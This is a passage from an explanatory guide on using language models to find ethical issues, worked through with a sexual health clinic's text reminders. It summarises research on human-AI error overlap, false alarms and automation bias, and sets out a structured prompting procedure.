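When the model raises a false alarm about the cost of receiving a text, the manager crosses it out. In the nurse's case, the model could warn of danger to a partner who already knows about it or whom the patient no longer sees, and acting on that warning would break the patient's confidence without protecting anyone. Medicine has long dealt with false alarms that do more than waste time. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a mammography experiment from 2003, software that marked suspicious areas helped 19 radiologists find 42% of the cancers in a difficult set, up from 32%. It also raised the share of healthy women they would have recalled for more tests from 17% to 24%.

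A missed problem is usually worse than a false alarm, because nothing in the output draws attention to it. Misses may also be more common. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models on engineering requirements (statements of what a system must do) and found that they were much more likely to overlook a real problem than to invent one. If a model flags no problems, that is therefore only weak evidence that the reminder is fine, and someone else still needs to check it.

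That second look has to be independent. Many hospitals ask two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports that even where observers saw nurses carry out over 90% of the required second checks, only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The manager is partly protected from the model's influence because she wrote her own list before she saw the model's. A colleague who reads both lists before looking at the template would add much less than one who looks at the template first.

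If every other precaution fails, an error does less damage when it can be reversed. The manager can change the template tomorrow, but she cannot take back a message that a jealous partner has already read, so even the good use is only partly reversible. The nurse cannot undo a disclosure at all. *EthicAlly* (2025) presents a prototype that helps researchers in the social sciences and humanities with ethics review. It describes a similar worst case, in which a mistake seriously harms study participants and it is unclear who is responsible. The paper offers the tool as support and does not propose that it replace human oversight.

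The sixth test is whether people who use the model for a task will still be able to judge its output in later cases. Some of Anthropic's staff worried that they were losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code. Deskilling, or losing an ability by leaving it to a tool, would gradually make a task that passes the first test fail it. The manager still practises noticing problems every time she writes her own list. A nurse who follows recommendations gets no practice in weighing the considerations, and will be less able to spot a bad recommendation later.

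Finally, people sometimes have a claim to a human decision, however accurate the model is. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML, a large machine learning conference, let authors insist on reviewers who used no language model. Authors did so for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers, although they work on such systems for a living. A patient whose secret the clinic may reveal has a stronger claim to a human decision than an author waiting for a review, and he will also want to know who is responsible for the decision.

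For most of these tests, passing one can make up for failing another. A manager who can't judge a model's summary of privacy law may still use it if a lawyer reads it before anyone acts, and a task with trivial consequences needs little checking. The last test is an exception, because better accuracy or more careful checking doesn't give someone the human decision they are entitled to.

### Adding to a human reading or replacing it

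A model that performs as well as a person when working alone may still be a worse replacement for that person when someone else reviews the work. Breast screening provides an example, although the AI system involved reads images rather than text. In double reading, one reader examines the images, and a second reader, who knows the first reader's result, makes the final decision. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI system alone detected almost as many cancers as the average radiologist (83.6% versus 84.3%). After the second reading, however, the pair had detected 90.7% of cancers when a radiologist read first and only 85.2% when the AI system did. The AI system raised more false alarms than the radiologists, which may have led second readers to discount its correct warnings as well.

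Replacing a person with a more accurate model can still introduce new errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that a machine that gets more cases right than a person may still get some wrong that the person would have gotten right. If a model finds 85 of 100 issues and an ethicist finds 80, the model's 15 misses may include several that she would have caught. A clinic that replaces her with the model finds five more issues overall, but it misses those several and never learns which they were. If it used both, it would still catch them.

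The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried adding AI reviews to human ones on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Among the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, but experts consulted for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gave concrete examples of AI reviews finding problems that a person would have had difficulty catching. One said that a model had found a possible error in a paper's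 raw code, which a human reviewer would not have opened.

People who use a model only to add to their own work do not always keep to that. At ICML, the more permissive of two policies allowed reviewers to use language models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. In an anonymous survey, 36.5% of the reviewers under that policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. Kim and colleagues attribute this largely to workload and to uncertainty about what was allowed. On a busy day, the manager at the clinic could likewise skip her own list and ask the model straight away, so that the model's reading would be the only one.

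### The point at which assistance stops helping

A person may look less carefully when a model is helping. Simple arithmetic shows how much of this an additive arrangement can stand. Let *h* be the share of real issues that a person finds alone, *h*′ the share she finds by her own effort when a model assists, and *c* the share of her misses that the model catches. Alone she misses 1 − *h*. With the model, an issue escapes only if both miss it, so the pair misses

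(1 − *h*′)(1 − *c*)

Assistance stops helping once this equals 1 − *h*, which happens when *h*′ falls to

1 − (1 − *h*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose the manager finds 80% of the issues alone. If the model catches half of what she misses, her own rate can fall to 60% before the pair finds fewer issues than she did alone. If it catches only a fifth, her rate can fall only to 75%, so a slight loss of attention would cancel the benefit.

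| Share found alone (*h*) | Break-even *h*′ if *c* = 0.5 | Break-even *h*′ if *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Skilled people have the least room for lapses of their own when they work with a model. If someone finds 95% of the issues alone, the model can add little, and a drop of a few percentage points in her own detection rate is enough to make the pair worse than she is alone. This fits the results of a study of mammogram reading. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed the work of 50 professionals on 180 mammograms and found that computer prompts helped the weaker readers and hindered the stronger ones.

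*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 29 professional developers found defects planted in small programs. Developers working alone found a median of 50%. Others started from a GPT-4 review that already contained 42% of the defects on average, and they also finished with a median of 50%. They therefore added only about eight of the 58 percentage points that GPT-4 had missed, or roughly one in seven of the missed defects. If they had searched for those defects as well as the unassisted developers searched for all of them, they would have reached about 71%. This estimate is rough because it mixes a mean with a median and assumes that the defects GPT-4 missed were no harder for people to find than the others. A current model would start with a longer list of real defects, but the experiment shows how a less thorough search can cancel out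 the benefit of a useful list.

The formula simplifies by holding *c* fixed as the person's attention falls. Suppose the manager alone misses 20 of 100 issues, and the model catches ten of those. With the model's list in front of her, she misses ten more. If the model caught all ten of these, the pair still misses only ten issues. If she missed them because the model had not mentioned them, the pair misses 20, as many as she did alone. In that case *c* has fallen from a half to a third, and the pair breaks even when she catches 70% of the issues herself, not the 60% the formula gives.

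The second pattern is more worrying, and there is some evidence for it. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed one group of readers mammograms with computer prompts and another group the same mammograms without them. The readers with prompts caught 52% of the cancers and those without caught 68%, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had not marked. The researchers had chosen a set with many such failures and could not assign readers to the groups at random, so the size of the gap would not apply to ordinary screening.

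### Correlated errors

The result of this calculation depends on *c*, and a model's overall accuracy is a poor estimate of it. A model is usually less accurate on the cases a person gets wrong than on other cases, because the same things mislead both. If their errors were unrelated, the model would be equally accurate on both groups of cases.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three online raters with Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 questions about matters such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI systems. The committees answered 62.5% correctly and Sonnet 65.3%, but Sonnet was right on only about 41% of the questions that the committees got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been near 65%, so shared mistakes reduced the number of committee errors that Sonnet could correct by over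 a third.

The overlap between models' errors and people's can be much smaller. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the majority verdict of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches with the verdicts of two models trained for the task on past decisions. The experts' majority was wrong on 52 pitches, and the models were right on 32 of those, or 62%, almost the same as their 63% on all the pitches. On this task, then, the models' errors were almost unrelated to the experts'. The models' special training may explain this, and the sample is small.

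For ethical issues, one predictable source of shared error is a fact missing from the file. If the clinic's notes don't mention that some patients share a phone, the manager may overlook this, and even a very capable model can't detect it from the notes. For such issues, *c* is close to zero unless the model's output happens to include a question about the missing fact.

A second model is a weaker safeguard than a second person. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors and 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right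 on 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors tended to coincide.

Users also rarely know how good a model is at the task in hand. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person in that position can be sure of gaining from a model's estimates. In their simplest case, she can if and only if

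γ < δ × *v*

Here γ is the largest positive covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the model's, δ is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the model's estimates and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. If the errors are unrelated or opposed, any model with some minimum of accuracy is sure to help. If they overlap, help is guaranteed only with a better model or a less skilled person. For a skilled person *v* is small, so even a modest overlap removes the guarantee, though the model may still help her. Byun and Wilder found that human and model errors did overlap on real forecasting questions. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't consistently remove it.

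Lists of considerations have an advantage over recommendations because the manager can keep both the person's list and the model's, so an issue is included if either of them noticed it. When the two give opposite verdicts, somebody has to choose. Choosing perfectly between the raters and Sonnet would have given 78.0% correct answers, but the many automatic methods of choosing that Shi and colleagues tried averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. Combining verdicts can work under other conditions. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several doctors and several models did better than doctors alone or models alone, because each made up for the other's mistakes. However, the study used written cases with known diagnoses, and a nurse with one patient and one model has no such group to consult.

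### The time that false alarms take

The break-even point depends only on misses, but false alarms matter too. A model that raised every conceivable objection would miss almost nothing, but the manager would have to dismiss a great many trivial ones. Suppose the clinic's documents contain 20 real issues a year, with *h* = 0.8, *h*′ = 0.7 and *c* = 0.5. The manager and the model together then miss three issues, where the manager alone would have missed four. If the model also raises 60 false alarms and each takes five minutes to dismiss, the clinic spends five hours to find one more issue. That time is well spent if the issue would have exposed a patient to a violent partner, but not if it concerns the tone of a greeting. If the manager's attention slips further and *h*′ falls to 0.62, the gain shrinks to a fifth of an issue a year, and each additional issue found takes 25 hours. False alarms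 matter even more when real issues are rare, as in screening.

False alarms take time to review partly because many of them describe real defects. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examines 27 reviews in which Claude 5.5 models rejected a correct change to a program. In 23 of them, the defect the model named was real, but the official solution had it too or it lay outside the task. A reader can't dismiss such a point as false, so she has to work out whether it matters, which in ethics is often the hard part. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment saved no time with the model's review, even when the researchers secretly gave them a list containing every planted defect, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

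One remedy is to accept different error rates for different kinds of issue. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes models that monitor an educational AI product and pass suspect output to human analysts. The developers cut false alarms to save the analysts' attention, but required the monitors for critical problems, such as self-harm and abuse, to keep catching all of the worst test cases. The clinic's manager could similarly ask the model to report any way a message might reveal that someone is a patient, however unlikely, and to mention other problems only if they would change what she sends.

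## Finding ethical issues in a case

Spotting ethical issues is one of the safer uses of a language model, but it helps only if the model lists an issue the person had missed. That depends a good deal on how the person asks.

### A procedure for building the list

The manager of the sexual health clinic first writes down the issues she can see in the draft reminder. Then she takes five steps:

1. describe the case neutrally
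2. ask for considerations and missing facts, but not for a recommendation
3. ask again, in a new conversation, from a different starting point
4. merge the lists, including her own
5. discard what is irrelevant

A neutral description reports what the clinic plans to do without arguing for or against it. "We'd like to send patients a helpful reminder" invites approval, while "we're worried about exposing patients" tells the model what to find. The manager includes dull details, such as the single line for a phone number on the registration form, because she doesn't yet know which details matter. She leaves out anything that could identify a patient. Her first prompt might be:

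> A sexual health clinic plans to text appointment reminders to patients. The draft gives the date, the time and the clinic's name. Patients write one phone number on the registration form. They can cancel by replying CANCEL. An outside supplier sends the messages. List every consideration that could matter morally. For each, give the fact it depends on and the reason it matters. Then list the facts you need but do not have. Do not recommend anything.

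Suppose the reply lists message previews on locked screens, patients who never agreed to receive texts, the supplier's access to phone numbers, the cost of receiving a message, and patients who cannot read English. It also lists as a missing fact whether each number belongs to the patient alone. The list is sensible, and a busy manager might not look for more issues.

Her second conversation starts from what could go wrong. She gives the same description and asks what would happen to each person affected if someone else read the message, or if it never arrived. The answers might look like this:

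| Person | Someone else reads the message | The message never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A violent partner who shares her phone learns about the visit, and when and where to find her | She misses her treatment |
| Partner | He learns from a text that he may have an infection | He may go untreated |
| Receptionist | An angry relative turns up at the desk | She spends the morning phoning patients |

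The first list had a question about shared phones, but it did not connect them with violence at home. If a patient shares a phone with a violent partner, removing the clinic's name from the message is not enough, because he can still see from the date and time that she is going somewhere she has not mentioned. He could also cancel the appointment by replying CANCEL.

The manager merges the three lists and combines the duplicates. For each item, she asks whether the fact is true at her clinic and, if so, whether it could change what the clinic does. She drops the cost of receiving a text because texts are free to receive in her country. She does not drop an item just because it is unlikely, since the harm could still be serious.

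She cannot settle the question about shared phones on her own, so she asks the reception staff. They tell her that the registration form has a field for a phone number but no question about whether it is safe to text. The clinic can add that question and agree on another way to reach patients who answer no.

### Noticing what matters among irrelevant details

The manager's full description has a drawback, because some models may be worse than people at picking out what matters from a lot of detail. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Discerning What Matters*, using two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. The models and members of the public answered the same questions about short cases. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action, and identified what other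 information would be useful.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections. In one, Emma, a technology reviewer, receives a product she finds "subpar and potentially harmful to users" and must choose between criticising it publicly and staying silent. The description includes both the danger and the choice. The 590 online assessors compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

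For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 30 unpublished stories, removing morally loaded words and surrounding the important facts with irrelevant ones. A moral philosopher picked the best 12. In one, Ethan visits a home that wants to adopt a cat. It is a warm day after rain, a train passes, and dogs bark. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes, and boxes and bags cover the floors. Ethan's boss tells him not to discuss what he saw with anyone else. The story never mentions neglect, so the reader has to notice that the children may need help. This time there were 586 assessors, and professional philosophers also answered the cases.

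Kilov and colleagues summarised the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses in paired comparisons into a score β for each competitor. The public's answers have a score of 0. The chance that an assessor prefers a model's answer to the public's is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

A β of 0.33 therefore means that the model wins 58% of the time, and a β of −0.35 means that it wins 41%. The table gives the scores for the first two tasks, with a dash where the model did not differ detectably from the public.

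| Model | Finding features, published cases | Finding features, new cases | Weighting them, published cases | Weighting them, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | – | 0.28 | – |
| GPT-o1 | 0.24 | – | 0.25 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | – | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

On the published cases, no model did detectably worse than the public on any task. GPT-4o was better than the public at giving reasons (0.18), and Llama 3.3 was better at reaching a clear conclusion (0.20). DeepSeek V3 (0.22), Llama 3.3 (0.20), GPT-4o (0.17) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.16) were better at identifying missing information. On the new cases, three of the six models did worse than the public at finding the relevant features. No model differed detectably from the public on reasons or conclusions,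 and only Gemini 1.5 Flash was still better at identifying missing information.

These differences are modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed most, winning 53% of comparisons with the public on finding features in the first experiment and 41% in the second. It is unclear how much of the change came from the irrelevant details, because the second experiment also had new cases, new human respondents and mostly British assessors, where the first had mostly North Americans. The models had probably seen some of the published cases in training. A cleaner test would compare answers to Emma's case with and without the weather and the barking dogs.

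The assessors are another weak point. They had no list of the features that mattered, so an assessor who overlooked Ethan's children could not credit an answer for mentioning them. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the assessors' choices. On average, 72% of assessors in the first experiment and 73% in the second agreed with the majority on a given comparison. This is above chance, but with about ten assessors per comparison, random choices would put roughly 62% of them in the majority.

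The models were also compared with a higher human standard than the label "the public" suggests. In the first experiment, four to six people answered each case and the researchers used only the best answer, but they used each model's first answer. The philosophers' answers, which the researchers had also selected, did not differ detectably from the public's on any task. Perhaps philosophical training does not help with everyday cases like these, or perhaps lay assessors do not recognise what it adds; the experiment does not show which.

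Newer models may be better at this, but the manager can easily guard against the problem. After the model produces its first list, she can ask it to go through her description sentence by sentence and note whether each detail could affect anyone. Shortening the description beforehand would be riskier, because she might cut the line about the registration form.

### Asking for a list instead of an analysis

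Kilov and colleagues' assessors had nothing to check the answers against. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, supplies a checklist for each of 1,000 dilemmas. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each set. The largest group, 39%, is about identifying the relevant considerations. The rest are about whether the reasoning is clear and weighs the considerations logically, and whether the outcome is helpful and harmless.

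Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a judge model, GPT-oss-120b, checks whether the response meets it. A response earns points equal to the size of the weight when it meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one. Its score is the share of the available points that it earns. Suppose the clinic's case had three criteria: noticing that a preview could expose a patient (+3), suggesting that the clinic ask patients how to contact them (+2), and advising the clinic to text test results (−3). A response that meets only the first would earn 3 points for meeting it and 3 for avoiding the third, so it would score 6 out of 8, or 75%.

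The developers applied the criteria mainly to thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Qwen3-235B satisfied 69% of the criteria for identifying considerations, GPT-5 56%, Claude Opus 4.1 53% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 32%. The considerations that models missed could be serious. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked the patients in a dilemma about using AI for mental health support.

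These figures are not a reliable measure of the share of issues a model can find. The traces of the commercial models were generally summaries, which may have dropped points from the full text. Long traces also have more chances to meet a criterion, which may be why the smallest model had the best overall score in three of the model families. The judge also makes mistakes. Its F1 score, which accounts for both points it wrongly gave and points it wrongly withheld, was 76% on the group of responses where it did worst.

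The developers had two groups of experts write careful analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, and even these averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A score of about half may therefore be normal for a good short analysis, because nobody covers more than 20 separate points in 500 words.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) make a related objection. (Lazar also worked on Kilov and colleagues' study.) A good analysis selects and organises considerations, so a model that leaves one out may still have been able to find it. They therefore gave models the philosophers' own task of writing at least 20 criteria for judging an analysis of the dilemma. The same judge model then checked whether each human criterion had an equivalent on the model's list. The table compares the results with the scores of the models' open answers on the same 100 dilemmas.

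| Model | Score of the model's open answer | Human criteria captured by the model's list (weighted) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

This is a reason for the clinic's manager to ask for a list, because the model may leave a consideration out of an analysis in continuous prose even when it is able to identify it.

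The size of the gain is less certain because the judge held the lists to a lower standard. A list only had to contain a criterion's underlying point, while an open answer had to meet the whole criterion, including any demanding wording. For example, one human criterion requires the response to honestly assess whether a small dormitory room is a suitable and humane environment for a German shepherd. A list that says "considers the dog's welfare in a dormitory" could get credit for that point without assessing whether the room is suitable or humane.

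The small models' results are a stronger reason for caution. Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, captured more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its open answers scored 18 points lower. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. Alternatively, the test may not distinguish perceptive lists from generic ones. Generic criteria such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" and "weighs short-term against long-term consequences" fit nearly any dilemma, and a lenient judge could match them to many specific criteria.

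Length alone does not seem to explain the high scores. In another sample of 100 of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists averaged 23 criteria, the same as the philosophers', while GPT-5.4's averaged 36. Zhu and Lazar do not report scoring each list against the criteria for a different dilemma, which would be a simple control for generic content. If a list about the dog also captured 60% of the criteria for a dilemma about a retracted scientific paper, 89% on the right dilemma would be much less impressive.

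Under the benchmark's instructions, criteria should reflect what most good responses would include, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 44% of the human criteria did not. One criterion required the response to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The two models replaced it with a broader one about the significance of the therapist's recommendation. After such rewriting, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

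This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, since a model should not lose marks for omitting one of many possible arguments. For issue-spotting, however, the most useful point is often one that most good answers omit. Almost any list for the clinic will mention privacy, but far fewer will mention that a violent partner could use the appointment time to find the patient. A criterion about that risk would probably fail the test of generality.

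People and models also seem to miss different things. Zhu and Lazar looked for points that only one side had raised in 100 dilemmas, chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most unmatched points. On average, a model's list had about five points that the philosophers' lacked, and the philosophers' had about two that the model's lacked. Many of the models' extra points were about presenting the reasoning well, such as linking it to the conclusion or framing the dilemma in a balanced way. Consequences, harms and benefits made up 36% of the philosophers' extra points but only 15% of the models'. The exact counts should be treated with some caution because GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points were unique and also had the best ratio of extra points to missed ones.

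In one of these dilemmas, Alex, a music journalist, must decide whether to write an anniversary article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's list included Alex's long devotion to the band as a possible source of bias, and a suggestion to consult an editor. The philosophers' list included neither point, but it did include the possibilities that another journalist might write the article if Alex refused and that the other band members might be blameless. All four points seem worth considering, and only a merged list includes them all.

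Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas. They say a model could do well on these and still fail when it has to identify what matters on its own. Their results therefore do not overturn Kilov and colleagues' finding about noisy cases.

### Repeating the request

A real document is a better test than a short dilemma. Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025), in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, used a research proposal of about 1,700 words. The researchers behind it wanted to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online, and study how the language in them had changed. Two ethicists reviewed the proposal independently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times, following nearly the same instructions.

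One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but they had only three in common: bias in the data, privacy, and the vulnerability of the children. All ten model reports included those three, as well as the question of whether the researchers could justify doing without informed consent, which only one of the ethicists had raised.

| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o reports (of 5) | Claude reports (of 5) |
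|---|---|---|---|
| Justification for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in selecting subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Methods that fit the research question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is research on human subjects at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single model report raised 7.6 issues on average, while the ten together raised 13, including ten of the ethicists' twelve. This supports the third step of the manager's procedure. Five Claude reports never mentioned bias in selecting subjects, but every GPT-4o report did, so switching models helped where repetition did not. Repetition helps with issues that a model raises occasionally. If a model raises an issue in one run out of five, three independent runs have a 49% chance of including it, and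 ten have an 89% chance. Later runs will mostly repeat issues the manager already has, so changing the starting point or the model is usually a better use of her time.

The instructions may account for much of the agreement. They suggested categories to consider, including informed consent, privacy, vulnerable populations and scientific validity, which closely match the four issues that appeared in every model report. The two issues missing from every model report, environmental cost and whether the study involved human subjects, were not among the suggestions. Suggested categories help ensure that a list covers the basics, but a person looking for unexpected issues should also run the prompt without them.

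The study provides little evidence about false alarms because Hey and colleagues tested only one proposal, and it had plenty of issues to discuss. They point out that a good review of a harmless proposal might raise no issues at all, and they suspect that the models' usual total of eight reflects the typical length of a chatbot's answer more than anything in the proposal. A model might well list eight issues for a proposal that has none, so the manager can learn little about how troubling her plan is from the number of issues on a list.

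### Starting from people and failures

Developers of AI products face a similar task when they try to foresee whom a product might harm. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for this that works much like the clinic's table. A language model lists the groups of people a planned AI system could affect, and the tool pairs each group with each way the system could fail, such as rejecting a good job applicant or accepting a bad one. Crowd workers and a language model then complete an unfinished story ("you may be harmed because...") for each combination.

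Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five uses of AI, including hiring and diagnosing disease, with 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, a model from 2020. They judged only 7% of the 4,113 suggested harms to be nonsensical or not really harms. This is a weak test, since a suggested harm can make sense and still be trivial or far-fetched.

The type of failure described in the prompt influenced the answers. For a system that removes toxic posts, prompts about overlooking a toxic post produced more examples of demeaning or stereotyped portrayals, while prompts about wrongly flagging a harmless one produced more examples of lost opportunities and resources. Specifying whether the failure happened once or repeatedly made no detectable difference. Naming a particular harm, such as financial strain, produced more examples of that harm. People looking for different harms should therefore vary the failure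 in the prompt rather than name a harm in advance.

Crowd workers and GPT-3 together covered more kinds of harm than either did alone. For the system that removes toxic posts, they averaged 18.5 kinds per affected group, compared with 13.9 for the crowd and 12.9 for GPT-3. The combined set also contained about twice as many examples, so part of the increase would probably have appeared if the crowd had written more. But the two sources also tended to list different harms, with legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning portrayals more common in the crowd's examples, and poor service, lost resources and damage to well-being more common in GPT-3's.

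Nine professionals and academics who work on responsible AI reviewed the results. They found harms they believed they would have missed, but disagreed about whether a team should see the list before or after making its own. They also warned that people using the tool review harms instead of coming up with them, and that reviewing can be demanding. The manager will have the same problem if her table has ten rows and six columns.

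Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, tested whether using a tool that suggests possible harms changes which harms people can later find without it. The tool, also called Farsight, appears beside the window where a developer writes a prompt. It shows news reports of related AI failures, along with a language model's suggestions of possible uses, affected people and harms. The 42 participants, all recruited at Google, first listed the harms of an email summariser unaided. For a second product, they used Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser unaided.

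Participants who had used Farsight found 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version found 3.0 more. Those who had used the written guide did not improve. Many participants said they had moved from thinking about the product's faults to thinking about the people using it. Participants did the last task soon after using the tool, so the study does not show how long the improvement lasts.

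Although the number of harms found increased, their average likelihood and severity did not change detectably, according to seven raters with experience in responsible AI. But the raters agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so the study could easily have missed a real change in either direction. This disagreement among experienced people about which harms matter also shows how hard the last step of the procedure is. Participants disagreed too. Some thought it important that students without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, while others did not accept this as a harm of the app at all.

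The tool's suggestions were sometimes most useful when people combined them to find new issues. For a system that detects toxic text, Farsight suggested that moderators might use it to find toxic posts and that hate groups might use it to recruit people. One participant combined these and added that moderators could receive death threats from groups that felt censored. The clinic's most serious problem came from a similar combination, which is a good reason to read a merged list as a whole before crossing anything out.

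Teams can also start from past incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new AI product with 2,034 recorded incidents and shows the most relevant ones. A language model judged the tool's ranking better than a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, and people checked only a sample of those judgments. The ranking was also learned from relevance scores supplied by GPT-4o. The result therefore shows that the tool is good at picking incidents that a language model rates as relevant, which may not be the ones that help a team notice a real danger.

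Twenty-one people familiar with AI also tried the tool. They considered a broader range of risks with it and pointed out what it lacked. Its original eight features described the technology, the setting and the intended users. After the participants' comments, Tang and colleagues added 13 more, including the vulnerable groups a product could affect and the safeguards already in place. At the clinic, those two features would have drawn attention to the patients with violent partners and the question missing from the registration form.

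## Seeing a case from other people's positions

The clinic's manager discovered the danger to patients with violent partners by asking how a text message would affect each person involved. Asking explicitly about other people helps because a model biased toward its user tends to leave them out. A language model can help people see a case from others' positions in four ways.

| Technique | What the user supplies | What the model returns | Typical failure |
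|---|---|---|---|
| List who is affected | A neutral description of the plan | People, and what each could gain or lose | Only the obvious groups and the most common values |
| Speak as one of them | The plan and a description of one person | That person's reaction, in the first person | An outsider's idea of the person, or one voice for a varied group |
| Argue for a rejected view | The view and the reasons for rejecting it | The best case its supporters could make | A caricature, or a contrived case for something nobody believes |
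| Draft a shared statement | What each member of a divided group thinks | A text that all of them might accept | A text that loses the minority's view |

### Trying three of them on the clinic's plan

The clinic now plans to leave its name out of the messages and to ask on the registration form whether each number is safe to text. Before printing the form, the manager asks a model who the plan affects. The model lists patients, partners and receptionists, as she expected, but also the stranger who takes over a patient's old phone number and receives the patient's reminders. The manager realises she doesn't know how often the clinic checks patients' numbers.

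She then asks the model to speak as a patient who shares a phone with her husband. The model might reply, "He'll be sitting next to me when I fill in the form. If I tick 'not safe', he'll ask me why." No patient has said this, so it is not evidence of what patients would do. But the receptionists can tell her whether couples fill in the form together, and if they do, a nurse could ask about safety in private instead.

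Finally, she asks for the strongest case for naming the clinic, an option she has rejected to protect privacy. A good answer would be that hiding the name suggests a visit is shameful, and that shame keeps people from getting tested. This is a stronger argument than that a name looks professional. She may still leave the name out by default and let patients choose to include it. To check that the argument isn't a caricature, she can show it to a colleague who favours naming the clinic and ask whether he would put it that way.

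### The range of values a model brings up

Models can list many different values when asked. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties relevant to 31,000 situations that people had typed into the Delphi demonstration. GPT-4 also labelled each item as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly either. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. In a 10% sample of the 218,000 items, all three annotators rated 91% as good, and they suggested a missing item 0.35% of the time. A further 613 Americans from varied backgrounds reviewed items for 100 situations, and their responses did not differ detectably between demographic groups.

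The low rate of suggestions is weaker evidence that the lists are complete than it seems, because people who review a plausible list seldom add to it and crowd workers have little reason to try. Zhu and Lazar found gaps in models' lists by comparing them with lists that philosophers had written independently.

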